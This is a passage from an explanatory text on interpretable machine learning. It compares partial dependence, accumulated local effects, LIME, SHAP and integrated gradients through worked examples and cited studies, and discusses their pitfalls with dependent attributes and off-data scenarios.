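where b and the weights αᵢ come from training and k measures similarity. With the common Gaussian kernel, k shrinks towards zero as the distance grows, so far from all the data the sum vanishes and the prediction returns to the constant b. How far is "far" depends on the width of the kernel, which the analyst or the algorithm sets. With a polynomial kernel, f is a polynomial and can grow without limit instead. Three models with equally good test scores can therefore give three quite different predictions for the same off-data scenario.

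Simple models can extrapolate better if their form matches the true relationship. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, the outcome was a linear function of the attributes, and linear regression extrapolated correctly however strongly the attributes were correlated. In real problems, we rarely know that the relationship is linear.

### Two ways to treat the other attributes

Partial dependence creates off-data scenarios because it averages over the overall distribution of the other attributes X_C, whatever value v it gives to attribute j. This is *marginal* averaging. *Conditional* averaging uses only values of the other attributes that occur together with v:

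conditional average at v = E[ f(v, X_C) | X_j = v ].

If v is an age of 10, the marginal average includes pensioners whose age has been changed to 10, while the conditional average includes only ten-year-olds. Real data may include few cases at exactly v, so a basic estimate of the conditional average uses cases close to v.

Conditional averages use only combinations of values that occur in the data, but they mix the effects of different attributes. In the example with x1 + x2², the conditional average at x1 = v is v plus the average of x2² among cases with that x1, or roughly v + v². The conditional average for x2 is almost the same curve, even though x1 has a linear effect and x2 a quadratic one. Apley found the same result with a decision tree fitted to a noiseless version of these data. He compares this to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression, so that a correlated variable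 takes over its effect.

A conditional average can therefore vary with an attribute that the model doesn't use. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns about this and describes marginal methods as true to the model and conditional methods as true to the data. The choice between marginal and conditional methods also arises when SHAP divides a prediction into contributions.

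### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed a third curve, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), which avoids long jumps away from the data without mixing the attributes' effects in this way. The version that later authors usually cite is by Apley and Zhu, from 2020. It works as follows for attribute j:

1. Divide the range of the attribute into K bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. Call the edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K.
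2. For each case, make two copies. In one, set the attribute to the lower edge of the case's own bin, and in the other, to the upper edge. Leave the other attributes alone.
3. Run the model on both copies and subtract the lower prediction from the upper one.
4. Average these differences within each bin.
5. Add up the averages from the first bin to the bin that contains v.
6. Subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero over the data.

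In symbols, with n_k cases in bin k,

ALE(v) = Σ (1/n_k) · Σ [ f(z_k, x_C of case i) − f(z_{k−1}, x_C of case i) ] − constant,

where the outer sum runs over the bins up to the one containing v, and the inner sum over the cases in bin k.

Subtracting the predictions for the two copies of a case solves the mixing problem. For the function x1 + x2², both copies have the same x2, so x2² cancels and only the change in x1 remains. Each copy moves at most to the edge of its own bin, so it stays within one bin width of a real case. Nobody's age changes by more than a few years, so the calculation no longer includes the retired child.

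ALE also needs fewer predictions than partial dependence, which needs one for each case at every grid point. ALE needs only two per case. With census records of 30,162 people, an ALE curve with 500 bins took about 9 seconds to compute on Apley's laptop, and a partial dependence curve with 100 grid points took about 9 minutes. The two curves were nearly identical, so dependence between attributes doesn't always distort partial dependence.

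ALE also has drawbacks. Each step uses only the cases in one bin, and errors in early bins carry over to all later ones. In simulations, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, found that ALE is particularly sensitive to the number of cases. They also found that computing these curves on training data added negligible bias compared with held-out data, which are cleaner in theory, and that the larger number of training cases mattered more.

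If an ALE curve rises by 3 between ages 20 and 70, the prediction for a given 20-year-old would not necessarily rise by 3 if we changed her age to 70, because the early steps of the curve come from young people and the late ones from old people, whose other attributes differ. ALE also still averages within bins, so opposite effects can cancel. In the small model, for example, the ALE curve for x2 is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

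### One function, three curves

The three methods give clearly different results when a model multiplies two attributes. Let f = x1·x2, where x2 equals x1 in every case and both have a mean of zero.

- **Partial dependence.** Setting x1 to v and averaging over all values of x2 gives v · E(x2) = v · 0 = 0.
- **Conditional average.** Cases with x1 = v also have x2 = v, so the average is v · v = v².
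- **Accumulated local effects.** The slope of f in the direction of x1 is x2, which equals z for cases at x1 = z. Adding up the slopes from 0 to v gives v²/2, up to a constant.

The last result is easy to check with one bin. For a case at 0.25 in a bin from 0.2 to 0.3, the predictions for the two copies are 0.3 · 0.25 = 0.075 and 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.05. They differ by 0.025, which is also how much v²/2 rises between 0.2 and 0.3. Apley works through the same function for normally distributed attributes with correlation ρ. His definition gives ρ(v² − 1)/2, but the result printed in the paper omits the division by 2.

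All three curves are correct, but they measure different things. Partial dependence gives the average prediction if every case had x1 = v and kept its own x2. The conditional average is the average prediction for cases that really have x1 = v, the same kind of average used earlier to learn about pupils' grades. ALE describes how the prediction responds to small changes in x1 among cases already near each value. None of them shows what would happen to a person if a change in their x1 also changed their x2.

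The example also shows how much the methods rely on off-data predictions. On the line x2 = x1, the functions x1·x2, x1² and x2² are identical, so training data can't tell them apart. Up to a constant, their curves for x1 are:

| Prediction function | Partial dependence | ALE | Conditional average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1·x2 | 0 | v²/2 | v² |
| x1² | v² | v² | v² |
| x2² | 0 | 0 | v² |

The conditional average is the same in every row because it uses only predictions for cases like those in the data. This is also why it attributes an effect to x1 in the last row, where the function ignores x1. ALE gives a different curve for each function, and partial dependence separates x1² from the other two, so both methods depend on predictions off the line. ALE uses only predictions very close to the line, but when the dependence between two attributes is exact, the data don't constrain even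 those. When the dependence is looser, real cases fall on both sides of the line, and the data support ALE much better than partial dependence.

Analysts often read several curves together, as if they could add them up. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proves that the sum of all partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model when attributes are independent, but not when they are dependent. For f = x1·x2, at x1 = x2 = v, the two partial dependence curves add up to 0, while the actual prediction is v². The two ALE curves add up to v², apart from a constant, and the two conditional curves add up to 2v².

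### Should explanations avoid off-data scenarios?

Hooker and Mentch want people to stop using partial dependence and individual response curves on flexible models with dependent attributes, along with a popular measure called permutation importance. This measure shuffles one attribute's values among the cases and records how much the model's accuracy drops. The case against such methods has four premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

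1. When attributes are dependent, changing one and holding the rest fixed moves cases to places with little or no training data.
2. In those places, the output reflects how the algorithm extrapolates rather than anything in the data.
3. The model will rarely receive such cases in use.
4. An explanation should describe what the model learned from data, or what it does with the cases it will receive.

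Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, though its importance varies, as the census example shows. There is good evidence for the second, at least for flexible models. In one of Hooker and Mentch's simulations, nine of ten attributes affected the outcome linearly, five of them with a coefficient of 1. When two of those five were correlated at 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above the other three in both forests and neural networks, and often above an attribute with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking for linear regression stayed correct. When the correlation was weak, the distortion disappeared as the number of cases grew.

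The disagreement is about the other two premises. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) explicitly states the third, that the model "will likely not be confronted with similar data points in an application". That is plausible for a model that receives clean records from the same population as before. But a bank's model also receives typing errors, false statements and applications from new groups of customers, and it scores them all unless another check stops them. For example, a mistyped year of birth can produce a record of a retired child. An auditor who wants to know how the model scores such records has to run it on them, and *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* accepts that extrapolation can be the right choice for this purpose.

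On the fourth premise, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) supports marginal averaging because the analyst sets the input by hand, so its value should not carry information about the other inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. A declined loan applicant needs to know about the bank's particular model, including what it ignores. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any particular model and may want correlated genes to share the credit.

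This seems the right way to settle the fourth premise, and it means the objection doesn't apply to single what-if queries. A query correctly reports what the deployed model returns for inputs that combine values never seen together, even though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the model's behaviour on them "extrapolation, not interpretation". But we have no reason to believe that the output is a good prediction.

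Partial dependence is harder to defend because it gives predictions for retired children the same weight as predictions for ordinary applicants, and the average doesn't show how much each group contributes. An auditor who cares about unusual inputs should look at them separately.

The alternatives that Hooker and Mentch recommend also have a limitation. One is to remove or shuffle an attribute, train a new model, and compare its accuracy with the old one's. When they tried a version of this on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature, which had looked important under permutation, appeared quite unimportant. But the new model can compensate for losing temperature by relying more on correlated attributes. The result therefore shows how much unique information temperature carries, which helps with the data question, but the original model may still use temperature heavily.

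### Checking whether a scenario is plausible

The easiest check is to mark each response curve with a dot at the case's actual value, as Goldstein and colleagues do. In the empty-quadrant plot, the curves for cases with positive x2 have no dots to the right of x1 = 0, so the rise there is extrapolation. In a forest that predicts diabetes, some curves for skin-fold thickness rise steeply at high values. Those curves belong mainly to younger people, and the dots show that the steep part is also extrapolation. For plots of two attributes, Apley marks the grid cells that contain no training cases.

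Analysts who look at correlations instead can miss a large empty region, because the correlation can still be modest. In the empty-quadrant simulation, the correlation is only −4/11 (about −0.36), although a quarter of the square has no cases. Two attributes can even be strongly dependent with a correlation of zero. A scatter plot of each important pair is safer, though it can't reveal a missing combination of three values.

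Another option is to restrict the range of each curve. Hooker and Mentch draw a curve as a solid line over the values that are plausible given the case's other attributes, and as a dotted or dashed line elsewhere. They could calculate the plausible range because they had generated the data, but with real data an analyst has to estimate it. They warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the average would then include different cases at different values of x1, and changes due to x2 would look like effects of x1, much as in a conditional average.

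The choice of grid matters even when attributes are independent. If a few people have enormous capital gains, an equally spaced grid puts most of its points in the gap between them and everyone else. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends using quantiles or a random sample of observed values instead.

When there are too many attributes to check with plots, an analyst can train a second model to estimate how common cases like the altered one are. The tool can then flag or reject any scenario whose estimated density falls below a cut-off. Hooker and Mentch caution that such estimates are likely to be inaccurate in high dimensions, where analysts need them most. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in the density estimate also affect conditional methods that draw replacement values from an estimated distribution.

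Borgonovo and colleagues generate altered cases that stay closer to the data. They convert each attribute to a normal distribution by rank and predict one attribute from the others. They then shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, add them back to the predictions and undo the conversion. For two attributes with a correlation of 0.95, the new cases stayed within the cloud of original ones, while ordinary shuffling scattered them across the whole square. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the dependence between attributes is a Gaussian copula. A Gaussian copula leaves no region completely empty, so the guarantee would not cover Goldstein and colleagues' simulation.

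Finally, the same curve is worth computing on more than one data set. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a support vector machine to detect heart disease, then altered the data to change a partial dependence curve. They kept the model the same, and each attribute's own distribution looked almost the same as before. The curve rose steadily on the original data, but the rise disappeared on the altered data. The ALE curve also changed markedly. Someone could do this to hide a model's reliance on an attribute, so an auditor should choose the data for these curves rather than accept what the model's owner supplies.

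## Dividing a prediction into contributions

A case with 40 attributes has 40 response curves, which is more than most people want to read about one prediction. A declined applicant may only want to know how much her income and her savings each counted against her. Contributions give her one number per attribute. The two best-known methods for calculating them are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's predictions near the case, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the attributes using a rule from game theory.

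### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated function may be nearly straight close to a single case. The method has five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by changing its attributes at random.
2. Run the model on each copy.
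3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case. The number σ is the *kernel width*, and a larger σ means a wider neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model to the predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count more. To keep the result short, limit the number of attributes it may use.
5. Report the coefficients of the linear model.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, LIME put the most weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this problem.

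For Case A we can work out the coefficients exactly. Suppose the copies are spread evenly over the full range of all three attributes, and the linear model may use all of them. With enough copies, the coefficient for x2 is

5 · (share of the weight on copies with x3 ≥ 0 − share on copies with x3 < 0).

| Kernel width σ | Coefficient for x2 | Coefficient for x3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4.98 | −0.17 |
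| 0.5 | 4.15 | −2.01 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.56 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

The coefficient for x1 is 0.2 at every width. In the narrowest neighbourhood, nearly all the weight is on copies with x3 ≥ 0, where the slope for x2 is 5. As the neighbourhood widens, copies with x3 < 0, where the slope is −5, increasingly cancel this slope, as they did in the partial dependence plot. At a width of 5, x1 has the largest coefficient even though it is the least influential attribute. Every row correctly describes the best-fitting line for its own neighbourhood, but the method doesn't specify which neighbourhood to use.

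The software's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of attributes, or about 1.3 for three attributes, according to *lime tabular*, a copy of the source code. For tabular data, the program departs from the recipe above. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that it cuts each attribute into four bins with equal shares of the data and draws copies from all of them. The linear model's only inputs are whether each of a copy's values is in the same bin as the original's. By the paper's formulas, Case A's coefficients for x2 and x3 would both be about −0.13 under the default settings, although its score is 2 points below the average.

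Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that the LIME coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's own, and that attributes a model doesn't use get zero, apart from sampling noise. But the factor of proportionality can itself be zero. In one of their experiments with a linear model, changing the number of bins from four to five made all ten LIME coefficients vanish. With a kernel model trained on wine data, a coefficient changed sign as the width varied. They recommend large widths because all coefficients vanish at very small ones, but in the small model a large width makes the slopes cancel.

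Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explain in *s-LIME* why small widths fail. When they explained one prediction of a random forest, every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1, and moving from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the attributes. LIME draws its copies without regard to the width and weights them afterwards, so a small width puts almost all the weight on the original case and leaves the linear model nothing to fit. Gaudel and colleagues instead draw copies at distances that match the width. The coefficients then approach the derivatives of the prediction function as the width shrinks, which would be 5 for x2 in Case A and zero for forests.

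Because the copies are random, two runs with identical settings can also disagree. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Using more copies reduces the instability but doesn't help in choosing the width, so anyone who relies on a LIME explanation should rerun it at several widths.

### Shapley values

SHAP compares the case with a whole population, so it doesn't require choosing a neighbourhood. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's joint earnings among its members. SHAP applies this rule to the attributes, dividing among them the difference between this case's prediction and the average prediction.

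The calculation needs a *value function* v(S), which gives the average prediction when only the attributes in the set S are fixed at the case's values. A model can't run on an incomplete case, so we have to fill in the other attributes somehow. With marginal averaging, we draw them from the population regardless of the values in S:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction over the population, which serves as the baseline. If S contains every attribute, v(S) is f(x). Now fix the attributes one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in v at its step. When attributes interact, the credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value of an attribute is its average credit over all possible orders. In every order the steps lead from the baseline to f(x), so the contributions always add up to

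f(x) − v(∅).

We don't have to list the orders one by one. With n attributes, the contribution of attribute j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ],

summed over all sets S that leave out j. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before j.

For Case A, with x1 = 0, x2 = −0.4 and x3 = 0.5, the value function is

| Attributes fixed | v(S) |
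| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| x1, x2 or x3 alone | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | −2 |
| all three | −2 |

Fixing x2 or x3 alone changes nothing because both have a flat partial dependence. The value drops to −2 only once both are fixed, so whichever of the two is fixed second gets the whole −2. x2 is second in three of the six orders and x3 in the other three, so the contributions are 0 for x1, −1 for x2 and −1 for x3. They sum to −2, which is Case A's score minus the baseline of 0.

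The contribution of x1 is zero because Case A's x1 is exactly average. The model still uses x1, and a case with x1 = 1 would get a contribution of 0.2. The other two contributions also depend on the baseline. If we instead compare Case A with a single case that has x2 = 0.4 and is otherwise identical, the difference in score is −4 and x2 gets all of it.

### What the uniqueness proof covers

People often prefer Shapley values to LIME because there is a proof that no other rule will do. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, list the four requirements:

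- **Efficiency.** The contributions add up to the whole amount.
- **Symmetry.** Attributes that add the same to every set get the same share.
- **Dummy.** An attribute that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If one value function is the sum of two others, the contributions are sums too.

Only Shapley's rule satisfies all four requirements. Biccari and colleagues prove that for a model with several outputs, such as the biological ages of several organs, a rule that meets the same requirements must divide each output separately.

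The proof takes the value function as given, though, so it doesn't help anyone choose one. Fairness between members of a team is also a different goal from describing how a model treats one case. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object that Shapley values can credit attributes that play no part in the formula that produced the prediction. Take a model that returns x1 when x3 is negative and x2 otherwise, with attributes distributed as in the small model. For a case with x3 = 0.5, the output is x2. But in half of the orders, x1 is fixed before x3. At that point the model could still return x1, with probability one half, so fixing x1 changes v by half of x1. If x1 is 0.8, its contribution is 0.2.

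Amoukou and Brunel consider this a fundamental fault and propose dividing cases into regions where the same attributes matter. Whether it is a fault depends on the question. To explain why this case differs from the average, we have to consider cases to which the other formula applies, and x1 matters for those. But someone who wants to know how the model arrived at this output would be misled.

### How software computes SHAP

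*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". For a linear model with independent attributes, each contribution can be calculated directly as the attribute's coefficient times its value minus its mean, that is, coefficient × (value − mean). For other models, the calculation uses every set of attributes, and the number of sets doubles with each added attribute. Twenty attributes have 1,048,576 sets, and each v(S) is an average over many model runs.

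An obvious way to save time is to draw some orders at random, along with random cases to fill in the missing values, and average the results. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* usually needs fewer model runs. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, to the values of sampled sets. Each set of size s gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) · s · (n − s) ].

With ten attributes, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the contributions to have the right sum. Lundberg and Lee prove that when the linear model is fitted to all the sets with these weights, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME's weights lack this property, so its coefficients needn't have the right sum.

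Trees allow an exact calculation without going through all the sets. *Tree SHAP*, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, relies on the fact that whether a case reaches a leaf depends only on the attributes tested on the way there. At a split on a fixed attribute, the algorithm follows the case's own branch; at any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. It tracks how many sets of each size lead down each path, which is enough to apply the Shapley formula. By additivity, the contributions for an ensemble are the sums of those for its trees.

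"Exact" here means exact for this way of filling in missing attributes. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found that Tree SHAP gave similar results to marginal averaging but gave more credit to the most predictive attribute, because trees tend to split on such attributes early. A later version of the software instead fills in missing values from a sample of background cases and computes marginal SHAP exactly for that sample.

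For neural networks, *integrated gradients* is a common alternative. It compares the case x with one baseline case x′ and moves between them in a straight line. The contribution of attribute j is

(x_j − x′_j) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_j ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

An attribute's integrated gradient is its total change multiplied by the average slope along the straight line from x′ to x. For smooth models, these contributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values do, but the two methods can divide the total differently. For f = x1·x2² and a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Shapley values give each attribute ½, while integrated gradients give x1 ⅓ and x2 ⅔. Integrated gradients are useless for tree ensembles because the slopes are zero wherever they exist.

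### Two versions of SHAP

Suppose a model uses x1 only, so f = x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 in all the data. Both are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* works through this example with marginal averaging and with conditional averaging, which fills in missing attributes using only values that occur together with the fixed ones. For a case with x1 = x2 = 1:

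| Attributes fixed | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ in one row. When x2 is fixed at 1, marginal averaging still draws x1 from the whole population, but conditional averaging uses only x1 = 1. The prediction is 0.5 above the baseline. Marginal SHAP gives all of this to x1. With conditional SHAP, whichever attribute comes first gets the 0.5, so averaging over both orders gives 0.25 to x1 and 0.25 to x2, even though the model never uses x2.

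This doesn't contradict the dummy requirement, because x2 contributes to the conditional value function even though it contributes nothing to f. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then used marginal ones as an approximation because they are much easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place, and that researchers who tried to improve the software by estimating conditional averages were making it worse.

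### True to the model or true to the data

The argument for marginal SHAP is that an explanation of a model should describe how the model uses its inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model without body mass index to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 participants in a US health survey. Conditional SHAP still attributed part of the predictions to body mass index, because it correlates with attributes such as waist circumference.

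They also explained a model of loan defaults and moved each applicant's attributes to their average values, starting with the attribute that contributed most. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. It had to, because a marginal contribution in a linear model is by definition the change from moving the attribute to its average. The simulations in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* also favor the marginal method by construction, because they measure errors against a "true" contribution that is the marginal one. These experiments illustrate the argument for marginal SHAP but don't add independent evidence for it.

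Frye and colleagues defend conditional SHAP. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Marginal SHAP now gave sex an overall contribution of zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. The zero is correct for the input labelled "sex", but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that men and women now got different treatment from before, because the network could reconstruct much of the same information from other attributes.

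Conditional SHAP can't prove discrimination either. It would also assign a contribution to sex if the model used a legitimate attribute that differed between men and women. The auditor would still have to find out which attributes carry information about sex and whether the bank has good grounds to use them.

Frye and colleagues' other experiment concerns the off-data scenarios that marginal averaging creates. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 attributes each. In normal cases, all 20 attributes were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five attributes showed the opposite value. A forest detected every outlier, so a good explanation should rank those five attributes highest. Marginal SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds when there was more. Conditional SHAP failed far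 less often. Marginal averaging mixes attributes from cases with different hidden values, which turns normal cases into outliers, and then compares the real outlier with them. The forest's only task was to recognise unusual combinations, which makes this an especially hard test for marginal SHAP.

Chen and colleagues also tested their example of the biologist, using measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. A sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, missed some of the 40. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of them than ranking by marginal SHAP. But training a different linear model that shares weight among correlated genes also helped and took seconds, whereas preparing for conditional SHAP took six hours.

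Frye and colleagues used data on drug use to show that conditional SHAP can help with the data question. They trained 1,024 forests, one for every subset of ten attributes, and measured how much accuracy each attribute added on average. The results matched the conditional SHAP values of a single forest trained on all ten. This works only if the model is good. Marginal SHAP is the better choice for the model question, despite its off-data scenarios. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems, since the conditional one requires a second model of how the attributes depend on one another. As the next section explains, neither version reliably indicates how a prediction would change.

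### Copies in a malware detector

Redundant attributes are common in practice. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) studies programs that flag malicious Windows files. Compressing or encrypting a file to disguise it affects its byte counts, measures of randomness and readable text at once.

The example of the exact copy extends to any number of copies. Suppose a model uses one attribute, and we add m − 1 others that each determine its value exactly. Under conditional SHAP, whichever of the m attributes comes first in an order settles the prediction, and the rest add nothing. Each attribute comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit, including the only one the model uses. With nine copies, the contribution of the attribute the model uses drops to a tenth of what it was, although the model hasn't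 changed.

The copies needn't be exact. If a model uses only B, and R merely correlates with it, the conditional contribution of R is

½ · ( E[ g(B) | R = r ] − E[ g(B) ] ),

where g(B) is the model's output. The sign depends on how B and R go together in the data. The same unused attribute can therefore count towards "malicious" in one collection of files and towards "harmless" in another.

Mohseni and colleagues tested the dilution on EMBER-2018, a public data set of Windows files, with two kinds of boosted trees. They added one exact copy of each of 20 attributes. With LightGBM trees, the total credit of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% implied by the proof. Accuracy did not change. But when they added up to 100 copies, the loss settled between 40% and 50%, whereas the proof implies 99% for 100 copies. The results with XGBoost trees were erratic.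 Some groups of attributes lost more than 80% of their credit, others gained credit, and the median loss was about 29%.

They describe the detectors as held fixed and attribute all these shifts to SHAP. But they explain the plateau by the fact that additional copies enter few or no splits, and the erratic results by how XGBoost chooses between identical columns. Fixed trees can't acquire splits on a new column, so they seem to have retrained the detectors with the copies included. If so, some of the credit moved because the new trees used the copies, and marginal SHAP would have shown a shift too. The proof still holds, but the experiment is weak evidence that conditional averaging caused the losses.

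Either way, an analyst can mistake an important signal for a minor one when many columns share its credit. Adding up the contributions of columns that measure the same thing largely solves this problem. In the proof, each of the m copies gets 1/m of the credit, so their contributions add up to the full credit.

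## Why a contribution does not say how the prediction would change

SHAP gives Case A's x2 a contribution of −1, and the model declines the case. The negative sign does not mean that x2 is too high. Case A's curve for x2 is 5·x2, so lowering x2 would make the score worse, and raising it to 0.2 would get the case approved. The size of a contribution also does not show how much the score would change if x2 changed. If Case A had x2 = 0, the contribution of x2 would be 0, but the slope would still be 5.

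The slope measures the *sensitivity* of the prediction to x2, which is how much the prediction changes when x2 changes. A contribution measures something else, and it can differ from the slope in both size and sign.

### Two different comparisons

A contribution compares the case with a baseline, while a what-if query compares it with an altered version of itself. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that a Shapley contribution measured against a population is the average of the contributions measured against each of its members. For Case A, we can work this out by taking one member of the population as the reference and calling its values r2 and r3:

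- If r3 is at least 0, the slope for x2 is 5 whether we use Case A's x3 or the reference's. So x2 gets 5 · (−0.4 − r2), which averages −2 because r2 averages 0.
- If r3 is below 0, the slope is 5 with Case A's x3 and −5 with the reference's. The two orders of fixing the attributes cancel, and x2 gets 0.

Each group contains half of the population, so the contribution is −1. The what-if query for x2 = −0.3 involves only Case A and its altered copy, which both have x3 = 0.5, so cases with x3 below 0 don't affect the result.

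A contribution is measured against a baseline, so its sign can change while the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the function f = x1 − x2² and a person with x2 = 4. The slope for x2 is −8 at that point, so raising x2 slightly lowers the score. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x2² is 13 and the contribution of x2 is −16 + 13 = −3. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the contribution is −16 + 28 = +12.

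A more careful reader would also check whether the value is above or below average. In the first population, 4 is above average and counts against the person. In the second, it is below average and counts in the person's favour. Both suggest that the score falls as x2 rises. This rule always gives the right direction for a linear model, where the contribution divided by the distance from the mean is exactly the coefficient. For Case A, the same division gives −1 / −0.4 = 2.5, which has the right sign but is half the correct slope, because x3 received the other half of the credit.

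The rule fails for curves that change direction. Suppose f = v², with v spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average prediction is 1/3, so at v = 0.3 the contribution is 0.09 − 0.33 = −0.24. Because 0.3 is above the average v of 0 and its contribution is negative, the rule implies that the prediction falls as v rises, but it rises. The rule is wrong for every v between −0.58 and 0.58 except 0, which is 58% of cases, so it does worse than random guessing.

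Interactions can also break it. If the small model's slope for x2 is changed from −5 to −20 when x3 is below 0, case A keeps the same score and the same curve for x2, because its x3 is 0.5. But fixing x2 alone now moves the average prediction from 0 to −7.5 · (−0.4) = 3, and the contribution of x2 becomes ½ · 3 + ½ · (−2) = +0.5. Since x2 is below average and its contribution is positive, even the careful reader would now expect the score to fall as x2 rises.

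### A rising plot and a falling prediction

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) illustrates this problem with a model that predicts heart disease. In its hypothetical example, a doctor has a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP contribution for age is −0.22. The doctor looks at a *dependence plot*, which shows many patients' contributions for age against their ages. The contributions rise with age and reach zero at about 53, so the doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at an older age.

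Contributions that rise with age don't show that the predicted risk would rise if a patient were older. Günther and colleagues plotted the contributions for one patient and the 50 most similar ones, and the contributions again rose with age. But when the researchers varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

The difference comes from the contributions of the other attributes. A prediction is the baseline plus all the contributions. Changing a patient's age can change every contribution, but the plot for age shows only the contribution of age. Among the similar patients who had chest pain during exercise, the contribution of that symptom varied between 0.3 and 0.5, so it depended on something besides the symptom, possibly age.

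This can't happen in an additive model, where the marginal contribution of each attribute depends only on that attribute, and its dependence plot has the same shape as every patient's response curve. Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version for a group of similar cases. Suppose there are d attributes, and each contribution varies by at most ε (measured as a variance) among cases in the group with the same value of its own attribute. Then an additive model can match f within the group with a mean squared error of at most d²·ε. With 10 attributes, the bound is 100 times ε, so it is useful only if each contribution is very nearly a function of its own attribute.

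### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that such failures are unavoidable for a broad class of methods. They treat the use of an explanation as a statistical test. Someone sees the contributions for one case and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows when attribute j moves within a distance δ of its present value. For example:

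- **Behaviour 0.** The prediction barely changes.
- **Behaviour 1.** The prediction changes by more than some larger amount.

Another pair concerns the direction of change, namely whether the average prediction is higher just above the present value or just below it.

Two probabilities measure how good a test is. *Sensitivity*, in the statistical sense, is the probability that the test returns "1" when the model shows behaviour 1. *Specificity* is the probability that it returns "0" when the model shows behaviour 0. Both are worst-case values over the models with the relevant behaviour.

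The theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. *Completeness*, another name for efficiency, means that the contributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over the baseline. *Linearity*, as the proof uses it, means that when a model sums a separate function of each attribute, the method explains each function separately, so attribute j's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

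There are also two conditions. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine a given behaviour near the case with almost any behaviour elsewhere. And at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the case, since otherwise behaviour elsewhere couldn't affect the contributions. Under these conditions, every test that uses only the contributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

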